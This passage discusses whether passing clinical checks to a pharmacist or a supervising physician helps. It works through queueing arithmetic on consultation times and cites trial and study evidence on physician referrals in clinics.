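Passing a check to a colleague helps if the colleague has time to spare. Suppose a doctor sees four patients an hour for 14 minutes each, and a pharmacist then spends seven minutes on each. By the queue formula, moving a one-minute check from the doctor to the pharmacist cuts the long-run wait for the doctor from 196 minutes to 85 and raises the wait for the pharmacist from about six minutes to nine. If the pharmacist already serves several doctors and has no free time, the move only shifts the queue from the consulting room to the pharmacy.

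A colleague can also notice things that software working from the notes cannot. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial by Okeke in which sending one more physician to a public clinic in Nigeria improved the quality of care and patients' outcomes. The physician did far more than check colleagues' decisions, so the trial does not show what a second opinion alone would achieve. A physician's salary also costs much more than a software licence.

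Referring every doubtful case to that physician could soon fill the physician's day as well. In the study by Abaluck and colleagues, health workers said they would normally have referred 77% of their patients to a physician, although the study included many patients whom such workers would not usually treat. At that rate, a physician supporting three health workers who each saw four patients an hour would receive about nine referrals an hour and have less than seven minutes for each.
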